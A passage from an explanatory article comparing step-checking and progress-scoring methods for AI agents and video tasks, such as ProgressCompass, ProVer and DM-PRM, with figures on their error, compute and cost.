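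In ProgressCompass, the automatic version, one general-purpose model identifies the current subtask and describes what the video should show once the subtask is finished. The progress model scores that subtask, and another general-purpose model checks whether the expected result has appeared before the system moves on. ProgressCompass lowered one progress model's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining it. When the checking model didn't receive the description of the expected result, the error was 17.5 points, and the number of videos that got stuck on an unconfirmed subtask rose from 7 to 40.

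### What it costs to check every step

Continuing a 50-turn task eight times from every turn would take 400 continuations. ProVer needs 16, because it tests only the two ends of one segment. When Jung and colleagues trained the larger model, these continuations increased the amount of text the policy generated by 2% to 17%. The time per update rose from 3.4 to 3.7 minutes on ALFWorld, but from 1.4 to 2.3 minutes on the search task.

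DM-PRM scores steps without running continuations. Scoring the 128 attempts in one round takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.12, and a full ALFWorld training run costs less than $20 in scoring fees. On samples from four error-finding tests, Fan and colleagues estimate that a leading language model would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as the decision model. The ALFWorld training also took less time overall than training with GRPO, because the agent finished its tasks in fewer steps.

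Written analysis takes more computation, particularly in search, where GPRM's reading ahead increases token use by 72%. ProgressCompass must check each subtask before starting the next, so one video takes 115 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cut the average to 40 seconds per video by processing up to five videos at once, with no clear change in accuracy.
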